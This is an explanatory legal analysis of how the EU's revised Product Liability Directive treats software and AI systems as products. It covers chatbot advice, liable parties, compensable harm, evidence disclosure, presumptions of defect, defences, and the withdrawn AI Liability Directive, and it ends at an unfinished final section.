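# Software as a product: AI under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive

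## What the Directive covers: software, its makers and the harm they must pay for

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or the 2024 Directive, is the law under which people in the EU claim compensation for harm from defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive. The biggest change is that software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, so a company whose defective AI system injures someone must pay even if the company was not careless. The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026.

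This kind of liability is strict, so a defendant can be liable even if it was careful. Under the more common fault-based liability, a defendant pays only if it broke a duty of care, for example by skipping a test that a careful company would have run. Under strict liability, the claimant must still show a defect or persuade the court to presume one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The adopted law, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), opens with recitals, numbered explanations that guide courts in reading the articles but create no rights themselves. Recital 2 justifies strict liability, in nearly the same words as the 1985 law, on the ground that only liability without fault can fairly share out the risks of modern technological production.

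A directive is an EU law that member states must put into effect through national laws, a step called transposition. The deadline for this Directive is 9 December 2026. An injured person therefore sues in a national court under national law, and the court can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what the Directive means. With a few exceptions, Article 3 forbids states to give more or less protection than the Directive does, so most of what a claimant can get depends on the Directive's wording.

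Directive 85/374/EEC, the 1985 Directive, defined a product as "all movables" and included electricity, as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *VI v KRONE* (2021). It did not mention software. A program on a disc could count as a movable because the disc is one, but a program on a remote server fits the definition poorly. Kiefer, in *Software providers beware*, notes that the old law lacked clear enough rules on software, and lawmakers conceded in recital 3 of the revised Directive that the meaning of "product" had become uncertain.

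### What counts as software

Article 4 removes that doubt by adding software to the list of products. It does not define software, and the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) says the drafters left the definition out deliberately. The Institute, an association of European lawyers, wrote its own model directive in 2022 and believes that its work shaped the final law, so it knows the text well but is not quite neutral about it.

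Recital 13 lists operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples of software. Software counts as a product whether customers store it on a device, access it through the cloud or subscribe to it as a hosted service. The recital also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

Information is not a product, and neither are media files, e-books or "the mere source code of software". A file that directs a machine does count. For example, a faulty design file for a 3D printer is a product because the printer turns it into an object that can hurt someone. Services are not products either, but the Directive treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer controls it. The Directive calls these related services, and they never include internet access. Recital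 17 gives the examples of live traffic data in a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls other devices.

Free and open-source software, whose code anyone may use, study, change and pass on, is exempt if its developers make or supply it outside a commercial activity. Contributing to such a project does not count as placing a product on the market, and uploading the code to a public repository normally doesn't either. Developers lose the exemption if they charge for the software. They also lose it if they supply the software in exchange for personal data, unless they use the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. When a company builds exempt software into a product that it sells, the company is liable for defects in that software, not the volunteers who wrote it.

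It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers openly published AI models. A large company may give a model away to draw developers to its paid services. Article 4 covers both free and paid supply if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". The Directive does not define that phrase, so such a company would be unwise to count on the exemption.

### Harmful advice from a chatbot

The Directive covers software as a product but excludes information, and a chatbot is software that produces information. Whether its maker is strictly liable for dangerous advice depends largely on how far courts extend the Court of Justice's 2021 ruling in KRONE-Verlag (C-65/20), which held that a printed newspaper containing harmful advice about applying horseradish to the skin was not a defective product.

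On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended poultices of grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave them on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader kept a poultice on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. While the case was pending, the legal news site Mondaq reported that lawyers in Austria and Germany disagreed about such cases. Some thought a book is defective only if the physical object is dangerous, for example because its cover is toxic, while others thought dangerous content should count too.

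The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) went against the reader. The Court reasoned that a defect must lie in the product's inherent characteristics, which include its presentation and use. The advice was a service that did not concern the newspaper itself, which was only its medium, and the EU's legislature had left services out of the 1985 Directive. The publisher, printer and author were therefore not strictly liable, though the Court added that a claim based on fault might still succeed. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a case note in the *European Review of Private Law*, accepted the result but not all of the arguments.

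An AI company facing a claim over its chatbot's advice will surely cite KRONE. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) sets out this argument and two replies. The first is that KRONE concerned a finished product, not a component, and one far simpler than an AI model. The second is that a court could treat a model inside a larger product as a related service, like the traffic data in a navigation system, which the Directive covers even though it is information.

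The European Law Institute draws the line elsewhere, between information that a system only displays and information that it generates, and tests this on three versions of the horseradish story:

- A social media user posts the recipe with a typo, eight hours instead of eight minutes, and the platform's AI shows the post unaltered. The platform is in the newspaper's position and escapes strict liability.
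- The platform's AI writes the recipe itself from various sources and gets the time wrong. The platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system.
- Many users have posted the recipe with the correct time, but faulty training makes the AI pick out the one post with the longest time. Here too a function of the system caused the injury, so KRONE gives no shelter.

This fits the Court's reasoning fairly well. Paper and ink have nothing to do with how long a poultice stays on, but a chatbot is made to produce sentences, so a tendency to produce dangerous ones looks like an inherent characteristic. However, the Court stressed that the newspaper's advice concerned the use of "another physical item", and a defendant could argue that the same is true of a chatbot's horseradish recipe. The example of the badly chosen post also makes the distinction harder to maintain. Every feed and search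 engine selects content, so a claimant could describe almost any display of harmful content as a faulty selection.

A German court has already used similar reasoning to the Institute's in another field. In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich barred Google from repeating untrue statements about certain publishers that had appeared in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), the court held that the system evaluates, combines and rewrites its sources into new statements, and that these are Google's own. Advising users to check the results did not help the company. The order is preliminary and contested, and it protects reputations rather than health, so it sets no binding rule on product liability.

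American judges have long refused to treat the contents of books as products. They consider whether a book is readable, not whether it is accurate. *Unsettled Law* (2024) doubts that this approach suits generative AI, because an author writes for a broad audience, while a model adapts its output to one person and may drift towards what that person wants to read.

In the Institute's view, a defective companion chatbot that urges a lonely user towards suicide is clearly a product. But the Institute calls its approach tentative, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point. Others think existing law hardly reaches chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* warns of systems that shape human judgment with "no accountability whatsoever" and calls for a new duty of care. If the Institute is right, this warning is too pessimistic, at least where someone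 suffers bodily or psychiatric injury.

### Who pays

The manufacturer is liable first. Article 4 defines the term broadly to include anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts their name or trademark on it and so appears as its maker. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), concludes that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable as its manufacturer, even if another company built it.

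Many AI products are applications built on another company's model, which makes the model a component. If a defect in the model makes the application defective, the injured person can sue the maker of either, provided the application's maker built the model in or agreed to its inclusion. In Bertuzzi's example, a car's driving system contains a commercial AI model. If the model causes the car to hit someone, the model's developer is liable alongside the carmaker.

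If the manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, an agent in the EU with a written mandate, liable. If neither exists, the claimant can turn to a fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or ships the goods. Distributors are liable only if they fail to name someone higher up the supply chain within a month of the injured person's request. The same applies to online marketplaces that give buyers the impression of being the seller. These rules suit physical goods better than chatbots. When Europeans use an American chatbot directly over the internet, there may be no separate importer and there is no fulfilment service provider, which leaves the developer and its representative, if it has one.

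Under Article 8, a company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A modification is substantial if EU or national safety rules class it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the level of risk.

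Liability for AI models depends largely on what counts as control. A manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can still send updates, or if it consents to the change. This matters when a business fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further on new data. If the business downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on its own machines into something riskier and sells the result, it has probably become the manufacturer. If it fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers with the developer's tools, it probably has not, because the developer allowed the change and can still update the system. The developer then stays liable for the change, though the business may still become liable if it sells the result under its own name. Industry dislikes this concept of control. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that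 it ignores how software works, because software keeps developing and its features depend on how people use it.

When several companies are liable for the same harm, they are liable jointly and severally. A person with losses of €100,000 can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that company must then try to recover a share from the others under national law. A third party's part in the harm, such as a hacker's use of a security hole, does not reduce what the victim gets. Under Article 12, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract to waive its right to recover compensation from that firm. Large AI developers could ask their business customers for the same waiver, as Bertuzzi points out, though it is too early to know whether that will become usual. Article 12 does not cover waivers for large developers, so their effect would depend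 on national law.

Article 15 bars any contract term that limits or excludes liability to an injured person, including the disclaimers in a chatbot's terms of use. It also bars national laws that do so. Recital 56 gives financial ceilings as an example of such a limit. A developer whose defective model injures thousands of people therefore has no upper limit on what it may owe.

### Which harm counts

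Only human beings can claim, and only for the kinds of harm in Article 6.

| Harm | Covered? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Yes | Includes lost income, medical bills and funeral costs |
| Psychological harm | If medically recognised | Anxiety or distress below that threshold does not count |
| Damage to property | Yes, if private or partly private | Not the defective product itself, and not property used only for work |
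| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, if purely private | Any professional use rules out a claim; leaks do not count |
| Pure economic loss | No | This is money lost without injury or damage to property or data |
| Discrimination and privacy breaches | Not by themselves | Other laws may give a claim |
| Losses of companies | No | An insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim |

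Compensation for pain and suffering depends on whether national law allows it. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives two examples of covered harm: a monitoring program malfunctions and a building floods, and a chatbot induces a user to self-harm.

Some of the limits produce odd results. If an AI agent wipes a freelance designer's laptop, the designer can claim for lost family photographs but not for lost client files. If the agent wrecked the laptop itself, the designer could claim for all of it, because the Directive covers property used partly for work but excludes data used partly for work. Recital 22 explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid too many lawsuits over data. Even the claim for the photographs may fail if the designer can restore them from a backup at no cost, since there may then be no loss. And if a defective driving system crashes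 the car it came with, the owner can claim for injuries and for other damaged property, such as a bicycle borrowed from a neighbour, but not for the car.

The exclusion of pure economic loss matters most for AI agents, because an agent that shops, books or invests is much more likely to lose its user's money than to injure anyone. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October 2026 that they would bear such losses themselves if they gave an AI agent their login details. The 2024 Directive gives a European who loses money this way no claim against the agent's maker. The European Law Institute says the Directive also excludes purely financial losses from flawed investment software, and that much of the harm typical of AI, such as discrimination, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, will often fall outside Article 6.

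### The start date, and a model released in November 2026

The Directive's first published version applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026". Article 21 repeals the 1985 Directive from 9 December and keeps it only for products placed on the market before that date, so neither law would have covered products placed on the market on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

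Which Directive applies depends on when the product reached the market, not when the injury happened. Suppose a company releases a new AI model to European users in November 2026 and updates it in March 2027, and in April the model's advice injures someone. The 1985 Directive governs the model as released, though it has long been unclear whether software counts as a product under that Directive. If the March update was an ordinary security patch, the 1985 Directive still applies. But recitals 39 and 40 of the 2024 Directive treat a substantially modified product as a new one. When the modification comes through an update or an AI system's continuous learning, the new product reaches the market when the change is actually made. So if the March update was a substantial modification, the 2024 Directive should govern the April injury.

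The claimant's argument could still fail for two reasons. First, Article 2, which sets the start date, does not mention modifications, so the argument relies on recitals and on Article 17, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims after a substantial modification. A court would probably accept that. The second and greater risk is the test for "substantial". Unless safety rules set their own threshold, a change counts only if the first risk assessment did not foresee it, and a general-purpose model has no narrow original purpose to depart from. A developer that predicted in November that the model would gain new abilities could argue in April that the model had not been substantially modified, and that the older, weaker law still applied.

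### When hosted software reaches the market

"Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Each toaster has its own first sale, but a hosted AI system may be a single installation that millions of people use over the internet without receiving a copy. The company may place that system on the market only once, when it opens to Europeans. Someone who signs up in 2028 to an unmodified model from November 2026 could then rely only on the 1985 Directive. Alternatively, each new subscription might count as a separate supply, in which case two people using the same system on the same day could have different rights. The words "first making available" seem to favour a single date, but they were plainly written with goods in mind.

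A company that hosts software may be supplying a product or performing a service. The European Law Institute would decide which by asking who is using the software, and compares a car buyer with a taxi passenger. It considers who chose the software for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts or data, and who checks the output. People who type questions into a chatbot do all of this themselves, so the chatbot is a product. A patient whose hospital runs scans through a cancer-detection system does none of it, so the hospital is providing that patient with a service. The system's developer has still supplied a product to the hospital and is liable for its defects.

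A social media feed is harder to classify, because the platform runs the ranking software and the user only scrolls through the results. Even if the platform as a whole is a service, its owner may be liable as the manufacturer of software that it made for its own use and "put into service". The Directive uses that term for the first commercial use of a product not yet placed on the market. The Institute relies here on *Veedfald*, a 2001 judgment in which the Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that a Danish hospital operator had made for use in its own hospitals. The Institute admits that the Court must decide whether that reasoning extends to an algorithm so closely tied to the service.

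## How a claimant proves that AI software was defective

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. The defect and the causal link are hard to prove for AI software, because the evidence is on the company's servers and even the company may not know why its system gave a particular answer. The 2024 Directive leaves the burden of proof on the claimant, but courts can order the company to hand over evidence, and in five situations they must presume part of the claimant's case unless the company disproves it.

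In a hypothetical case, a company launches a medical triage app in January 2027. Patients type in their symptoms, and an AI model tells them to rest, see a doctor or call an ambulance. In March the company updates the model. In April a user called Marta reports nausea, tiredness and an ache in her jaw, and the app tells her to rest. She is having a heart attack, and the delay leaves her heart permanently damaged. She sues the company. This example assumes that the court accepts the app as a product and its advice as something the software does, not mere information.

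### What counts as a defect

The test of defect in Article 7 is objective. Recital 30 refers to what the public at large may expect, so it does not matter how much Marta trusted the app. People cannot expect a triage app to be right every time, since doctors miss heart attacks too, but they can expect more of a product when its failure is more dangerous. The court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so, and Marta would argue that a triage app is a similar product.

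The company will probably point to its warning that the app does not replace a doctor. This helps only a little, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The company also cannot easily blame Marta for describing her symptoms badly, because reasonably foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse caused by lapses of concentration or the way children behave. A company that makes a triage app should expect frightened people in pain to leave things out.

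Two of the factors in Article 7 matter especially for AI. The first is the effect of a product's ability to learn or gain new features after its release. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The second is the moment at which the product's safety is judged. Courts normally judge a product by the safety that people could expect when it reached the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control through updates, the relevant moment is when that control ends.

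A security hole can also make a product defective, particularly if the product violates cybersecurity rules that protect safety. But the release of a better version in May would not by itself prove that the April version was defective.

Marta may also benefit from other people's lawsuits. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the Court of Justice held that a product from a series with a potential defect can count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. Recital 30 now allows courts to reason from one product in a series to another. Users of the same software version have practically the same product, so one successful claim could make later ones much easier.

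### How close a defect comes to fault

In *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, Rimkutė (2025) distinguishes production errors from design errors. If one bottle leaves the factory cracked, a court can compare it with the maker's own design. That rarely works for AI, because the version that failed Marta is the one the company meant to release. The court has to decide whether the design itself was safe enough, and it needs something else to compare that design with.

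American courts often use a risk-utility test, in which they consider whether a safer design was practical and whether its benefits would have outweighed its costs. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the American legal scholar David Vladeck expected courts to judge autonomous machines this way. A developer that adopts every improvement worth its cost has done roughly what a careful developer would do, so under this test strict liability for a design looks a lot like liability for fault.

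Hans Claudius Taschner, one of the drafters of the 1985 Directive, rejected the risk-utility test because it favours producers. In his view, a manufacturer that cannot make a product safe enough should not sell it. According to Rimkutė, fault-based liability requires care, while product liability requires a result. Suppose the company hired cardiologists and tested the March update on 50,000 old cases. This would be a good defence to a fault-based claim, but not to a claim under Article 7 if the app was still less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

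Taschner's reply works well for gross failures, such as an app that ignores crushing chest pain, but less well for Marta, whose symptoms were unusual. To decide what the public may expect in her case, a court will have to look at doctors, rival apps and feasible improvements, which brings it close to the American test. Rimkutė accepts that a safer alternative design can still support a claim, though it cannot decide one alone. In practice, Marta will want an expert to explain what a better app would have done, and hiring one is expensive.

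### Why claims failed under the 1985 Directive

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2018) was the first evaluation of the 1985 Directive. An outside study for the report found 798 product liability claims in the then 28 member states from 2000 to 2016. About 60% of them succeeded. Of the failed claims, 32% failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and 21% because the claimant could not prove that the defect caused the damage. These figures suggest that proving the defect was the bigger obstacle, although the Commission called proving the causal link the hardest step.

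The sample has large gaps. National databases were incomplete, the French figures left out first-instance rulings, and settlements were often confidential. The sample also excludes people who never claimed because they saw no hope of proving their case. It includes only one case about emerging digital technology, in which a Bulgarian claimant lost because he could not prove that his lost data had ever been on the faulty storage device. The evaluation therefore shows that proof was a common problem, but not how much worse the problem is for AI.

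Consumer organisations told the Commission that injured people had to pay for proof in advance and knew far less about the product than its maker did. Industry was mostly satisfied with the old law, and business associations thought it too early to change it for new technology. The Commission concluded that the burden of proof was a serious obstacle but that lawmakers could not simply remove it. In line with this conclusion, the 2024 Directive addresses much of the consumer organisations' complaint but aims to avoid reversing the burden of proof (recital 48).

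### Getting the company's evidence

Marta has a screenshot of the app's advice and her hospital records. She does not know how the March update changed the model or how many other emergencies it missed. Article 9 gives her a way to find out, in several steps.

1. **She sues and shows that her claim is plausible.** She does not yet have to prove a defect. The screenshot, the hospital records and a cardiologist's opinion that her symptoms called for an ambulance should be enough. Article 9 applies only once a case is before a court, though national law may allow earlier requests.
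2. **The court orders disclosure.** The company must hand over relevant evidence that it holds, such as test results, complaints and records of the update. Under recital 42, it may also have to create new documents by compiling or sorting existing evidence. The court could therefore order a table of missed emergencies before and after the update, but the recital does not mention new experiments.
3. **The court keeps the order necessary and proportionate.** Marta cannot search the company's files in the hope of finding something. A request for all of the model's training data would probably go too far, especially if the data included other patients' records.
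4. **The court protects trade secrets.** The company cannot refuse just because the evidence is secret. The court can instead black out parts of documents or limit who may read them and attend hearings.
5. **The court can require a clear presentation.** If the cost and effort are proportionate, the company must present the evidence so that Marta can easily find and understand what matters. A million lines of raw logs would not do.

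*New evidence law in product liability* (2025), a note from the law firm CMS in France, describes the duty to present evidence clearly as a real novelty. Independent experts have usually done this work there, but a company may now have to help the claimant build the case against it.

The company can also request evidence from Marta, such as her medical history, if it shows why it needs it. Marta's bigger problem is that she can use Article 9 to get evidence only from the defendant. If the app runs on another company's model, that company may hold the best evidence. Marta can sue the model's developer too, as the maker of a component, or rely on national rules about evidence held by third parties, which the directive leaves in place (recital 43).

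### When a court must presume a defect

Article 10 sets out three situations in which the court must presume that the product was defective. The first is a failure to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9. If the company withholds its test results, the court presumes a defect, and any doubt that remains at the end of the case counts against the company. CMS warns that companies may hand over more material than the claimant can handle. Judges will also have to distinguish a company that is hiding evidence from one that has none. That distinction matters to Marta because the app never saved her answers.

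The second situation is an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and Rimkutė gives the example of a cleaning robot that suddenly speeds up and injures its user. The user does not have to find the error in the robot's control software. If the app had told someone with crushing chest pain to go for a run, that malfunction would also be obvious. Marta's symptoms were subtler, so this presumption probably does not help her.

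The third is a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Rimkutė argues that not every breach has the same effect. If the breach itself makes the product unsafe, the product is defective under Article 7 and no presumption is needed. If the claimant can show only the breach, the court presumes a defect, which the company may disprove. Safety requirements that create no presumption can still count as one factor among many.

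### Which AI Act duties could help

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is the obvious source of such safety rules. It places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, these duties include risk management, quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy. A breach of the rules on risk management, oversight or accuracy could support Marta's claim, since these rules protect people's health, but a purely administrative breach, such as a missing entry in a register, should not. A breach of the logging rules could also support her claim, even though logging may look administrative, because recital 46 expressly includes products that lack legally required means of recording how they operate.

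However, most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A triage app may fall into both groups, because diagnostic software is usually a medical device and Annex III includes emergency patient triage. In that case Marta could argue for the earlier date.

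Both dates are too late for an injury in April 2027, so she would have to show a breach of the EU's medical device rules, which already apply. Even a patient injured in 2029 might be unable to use the AI Act against this app. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period in which systems already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

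The omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", one of the categories that make an AI system high-risk. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as one. If such a system injures someone, the claimant may be unable to rely on the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

Most of the AI Act's bans are already in force. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people took effect in February 2025. A person whom a chatbot manipulated into self-harm could cite these bans, but a court would first have to accept that a ban on a practice is a "product safety requirement".

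### How a 60% case can succeed

Two further presumptions deal with causation. Under one of them, in Article 10(3), the court presumes that a defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is typical of it. In Rimkutė's example, if a drone with a known navigation defect crashes, the owner of the damaged property need not prove that the defect caused the crash. Courts are to decide what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there may be few of these for a recent AI update.

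Article 10(4) is the presumption most clearly written with AI in mind. It can cover the defect, the causal link or both. To rely on it, the claimant must face excessive difficulties in proving them despite disclosure, and must show that what she cannot prove is at least likely. Under recital 48, she has to argue that these difficulties exist but does not have to prove them or explain how the AI system works.

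Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give reasons for such a rule. They studied hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They argue that even if the defendant handed over its documents, training data and logs, experts would struggle to prove what went wrong, because these systems learn statistical patterns that are hard to trace and can behave unpredictably in new situations.

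To see what the presumption changes, consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose the company's records show that the old version of the app missed 2 in every 100 heart attacks, while the March version misses 5. The court decides that the public must accept 2 misses but not 5, so the March version is defective. If the March version misses everything the old one missed, the update caused 3 of its 5 misses. The chance that the defect explains Marta's case is therefore 3 in 5, or 60%. Nobody can check whether the old version would have caught her heart attack, because the app did not save her answers.

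National law sets the normal standard of proof, which is often a high degree of probability. If Marta's court requires 90% certainty, she loses. Under Article 10(4), she only has to show that the causal link is likely. The Directive gives no percentage, but "likely" naturally means more than 50%. The court must then presume the link, and Marta wins unless the company disproves it. If the old version had missed 3 heart attacks in 100 instead of 2, her figure would fall to 40% and she would lose under either standard.

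The presumption becomes more controversial when the defect is uncertain too. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the app was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the injury. The chance that a defect injured Marta is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A court that considers defect and causation separately could presume both and order the company to pay, even though a defect probably did not injure her. A court that asks whether both are likely to be true together would reject the claim. The wording seems to allow either approach.

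Rimkutė concludes that these rules make product liability stricter than under the 1985 Directive, even though the claimant still carries the burden of proof. That seems right, at least for complex software. How much stricter liability becomes depends on how readily judges find that the claimant's difficulties are "excessive", which they must decide case by case.

### The company's defences

Even if Marta proves her case, the company can escape liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. Some are narrow. A company is not liable if it never placed the product on the market, or if obeying the law made the product defective, but merely complying with safety rules is not enough. The maker of a component can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. If the triage app used another company's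 model, that company might argue that the model was sound and that the app's design caused the error.

For ordinary goods, a manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The triage company could otherwise have used this defence, because the trouble began with the March update. But Article 11(2) removes it when the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Recital 51 adds that the Directive does not oblige companies to supply updates, but a company that leaves a dangerous vulnerability unfixed may be liable for the harm. If it supplies a fix and the user carelessly fails to install it, the court can reduce or refuse compensation.

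The development risk defence will probably be the most contested defence for AI. The company must prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, because recital 52 refers to the most advanced objective knowledge accessible. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice likewise held that the knowledge must have been accessible, as Rimkutė explains. The company has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it controls the app. If researchers publish a way to find the defect after the March update but before Marta's injury, the company can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered it.

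In Marta's case the defence should fail, because the company could have run both versions on old patient records and seen the number of missed heart attacks rise. The defence is stronger where a model fails only on a rare combination of inputs that no known test would have found. The developer would argue that nobody could have discovered this defect, and the claimant would reply that AI models are well known to fail in unexpected ways. The wording of Article 11 favours the developer, because the defence depends on whether the defect itself was discoverable. But under recital 32, makers of products able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable, which would have little effect if the behaviour being unexpected were itself a defence.

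Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that exclude the defence, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also exclude it in future for specific types of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest. In 2018 the Commission counted five states that had restricted the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain and Hungary for medicines, among other products, and France for products derived from the human body. Despite the debate over it, the defence accounted for only 4% of the failed claims in the 2018 evaluation. That share could grow with AI if more claimants meet the burden of proof, because companies would then need a defence more often.

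## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the law that remains

The 2024 Directive gives no claim to many people whom AI harms. Suppose a recruitment system marks a woman down because she took parental leave. She has no claim under the Directive, because discrimination alone does not count as damage. If a careless operator sends a delivery robot out in a snowstorm and it knocks over a cyclist, the cyclist has no claim under the Directive either, unless the robot was defective. Both must rely on national fault-based liability rules, which vary between member states.

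The European Commission tried to help such claimants with a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It proposed this law in September 2022, together with what became the 2024 Directive, and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What the proposal would have changed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have left most of fault-based liability to national law, including what counts as fault, which harm deserves compensation and how certain the proof must be. The proposal dealt only with access to evidence and one link in the chain of causation.

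Article 3 would have let a court order the provider or a professional user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about the system if a claimant showed that her claim was plausible. This went further than the disclosure rules of the 2024 Directive in two ways. She could have asked the court before suing anyone, if the company had already refused her request. She could also have obtained evidence from a company she was not suing, if she had done what she reasonably could to get it from the defendant. A patient suing a hospital over a diagnostic system could therefore have obtained the developer's test results without suing the developer. If a defendant ignored a disclosure order, the court would have had to presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care in question, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

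Article 4 addressed a problem peculiar to AI. A claimant may be able to prove that a company trained its system on poor data, but not that the poor data led to one particular output. The court would have presumed this link under three conditions:

1. The defendant had broken a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
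3. The claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, caused the damage.

The defendant could still disprove the presumed link. Only certain breaches of the AI Act, such as poor training data, inadequate human oversight or a lack of accuracy, could trigger the presumption against the provider of a high-risk system. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. It mostly did not apply to people who used an AI system privately, unless they had interfered with how the system operated.

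### Whom it would have helped

The Commission wanted the proposal to cover any type of damage and victim, including companies, to the extent that national law compensated them. *The EU considers changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, lists discrimination, violations of personality rights, damage to professional property and pure economic loss among the harms the proposal would have covered.

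In the recruitment case, suppose the employer had fed the system data on career breaks that was irrelevant to its purpose. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the applicant could have asked a court to order disclosure once the employer refused her request. If the records revealed this use of the data, she would have established fault, and the court would have presumed that the data led to her low score. She would still have had to prove that the low score cost her the job.

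Her claim might have failed at that last step. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that recital 15 suggested the proposal did not cover damage "caused by a human assessment" when the AI only gave information or advice. An employer could have argued that a recruiter read the score and made the decision. The article calls this a serious weakness, since people often follow such scores without much scrutiny, but argues that courts could have overcome it. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had already looked at how strongly a human decision relied on an automated score.

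The cyclist had a simpler case. Under the withdrawn directive, he would have had to prove that the operator ignored the instructions about snow and that the robot's failure to stop caused his injury, but he would not have had to explain how snow affected the robot's software. Under current law, he may have to explain this, depending on the country.

### How the proposal ended

Parliament put the proposal aside until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In September 2024, Parliament published a study that its legal affairs committee had requested on the proposal's likely effects (Hacker, 2024). The study found that the Commission had not examined enough policy options and had cut short its cost-benefit analysis, especially for strict liability. It recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and other software, and turning it into a regulation, which applies in every member state without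 national implementing laws.

The Commission instead listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025. According to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, the Commission gave "No foreseeable agreement" as its reason and promised to assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's AI rules at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog, American opposition may have contributed to the withdrawal, but the proposal's prospects were already poor.

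Parliament was divided too. Its internal market committee rejected the text on 20 May 2025 by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, and its notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October. Parliament could have challenged the decision before the Court of Justice, but on 3 December its legal affairs committee voted against doing so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

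### Was the Commission right to withdraw it?

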